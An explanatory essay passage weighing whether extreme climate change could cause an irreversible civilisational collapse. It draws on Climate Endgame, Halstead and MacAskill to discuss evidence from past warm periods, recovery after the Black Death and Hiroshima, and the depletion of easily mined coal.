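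Critics of his report answer that causes are hard to separate so far back in time, which makes it risky to assume that the earlier pattern could never return. Climate Endgame argues that people are now adding carbon to the air faster than at any known time in the geological past, and that by 2100 the total may pass levels that triggered earlier mass extinctions. Lower emissions make that less likely but don't rule it out, because the thresholds are very uncertain.

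Warm periods in the past provide fairly strong evidence against a runaway greenhouse effect, because the physics was the same then. They provide almost no evidence about whether civilisation would survive extreme warming, because farming began only about 12,000 years ago, in an unusually stable climate. Animals lived through the hot Eocene epoch about 50 million years ago, but their survival tells us little about a society that depends on cities and harvests and has nuclear weapons. Humans are far more adaptable than most species, which is one reason to expect that some would survive even if civilisation did not.

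### Would a collapse last?

A collapse would be an existential catastrophe only if the survivors were unable to rebuild. The limited historical evidence is encouraging. The Black Death killed perhaps a third or more of Europe's population in the fourteenth century without ending European civilisation. MacAskill points to Hiroshima, which recovered its pre-war population within about fifteen years of the atomic bomb. In both cases, however, the disaster was brief and people could rely on knowledge, trade or help from elsewhere.

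Extreme warming would last for thousands of years, so people would have to rebuild in the same hostile climate that had contributed to the collapse. Kemp's team calls this a latent risk, one that matters little in good times but becomes serious after another disaster, such as a nuclear war or a pandemic. Halstead agrees that survivors would face a less hospitable climate. This is probably a more important link between climate change and existential risk than heat alone, although nobody has measured how much harder recovery would be.

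MacAskill also worries that survivors might find it harder to industrialise again if people use up most of the coal that is close to the surface and easy to mine. Industrial societies first developed by burning this coal. Recovery would therefore be harder in a world that followed RCP8.5, because the climate would be hotter and less easily mined coal would be left. Under Medium or High, more of the coal would stay in the ground, and survivors might also be able to salvage solar panels and use the knowledge of how to make them.
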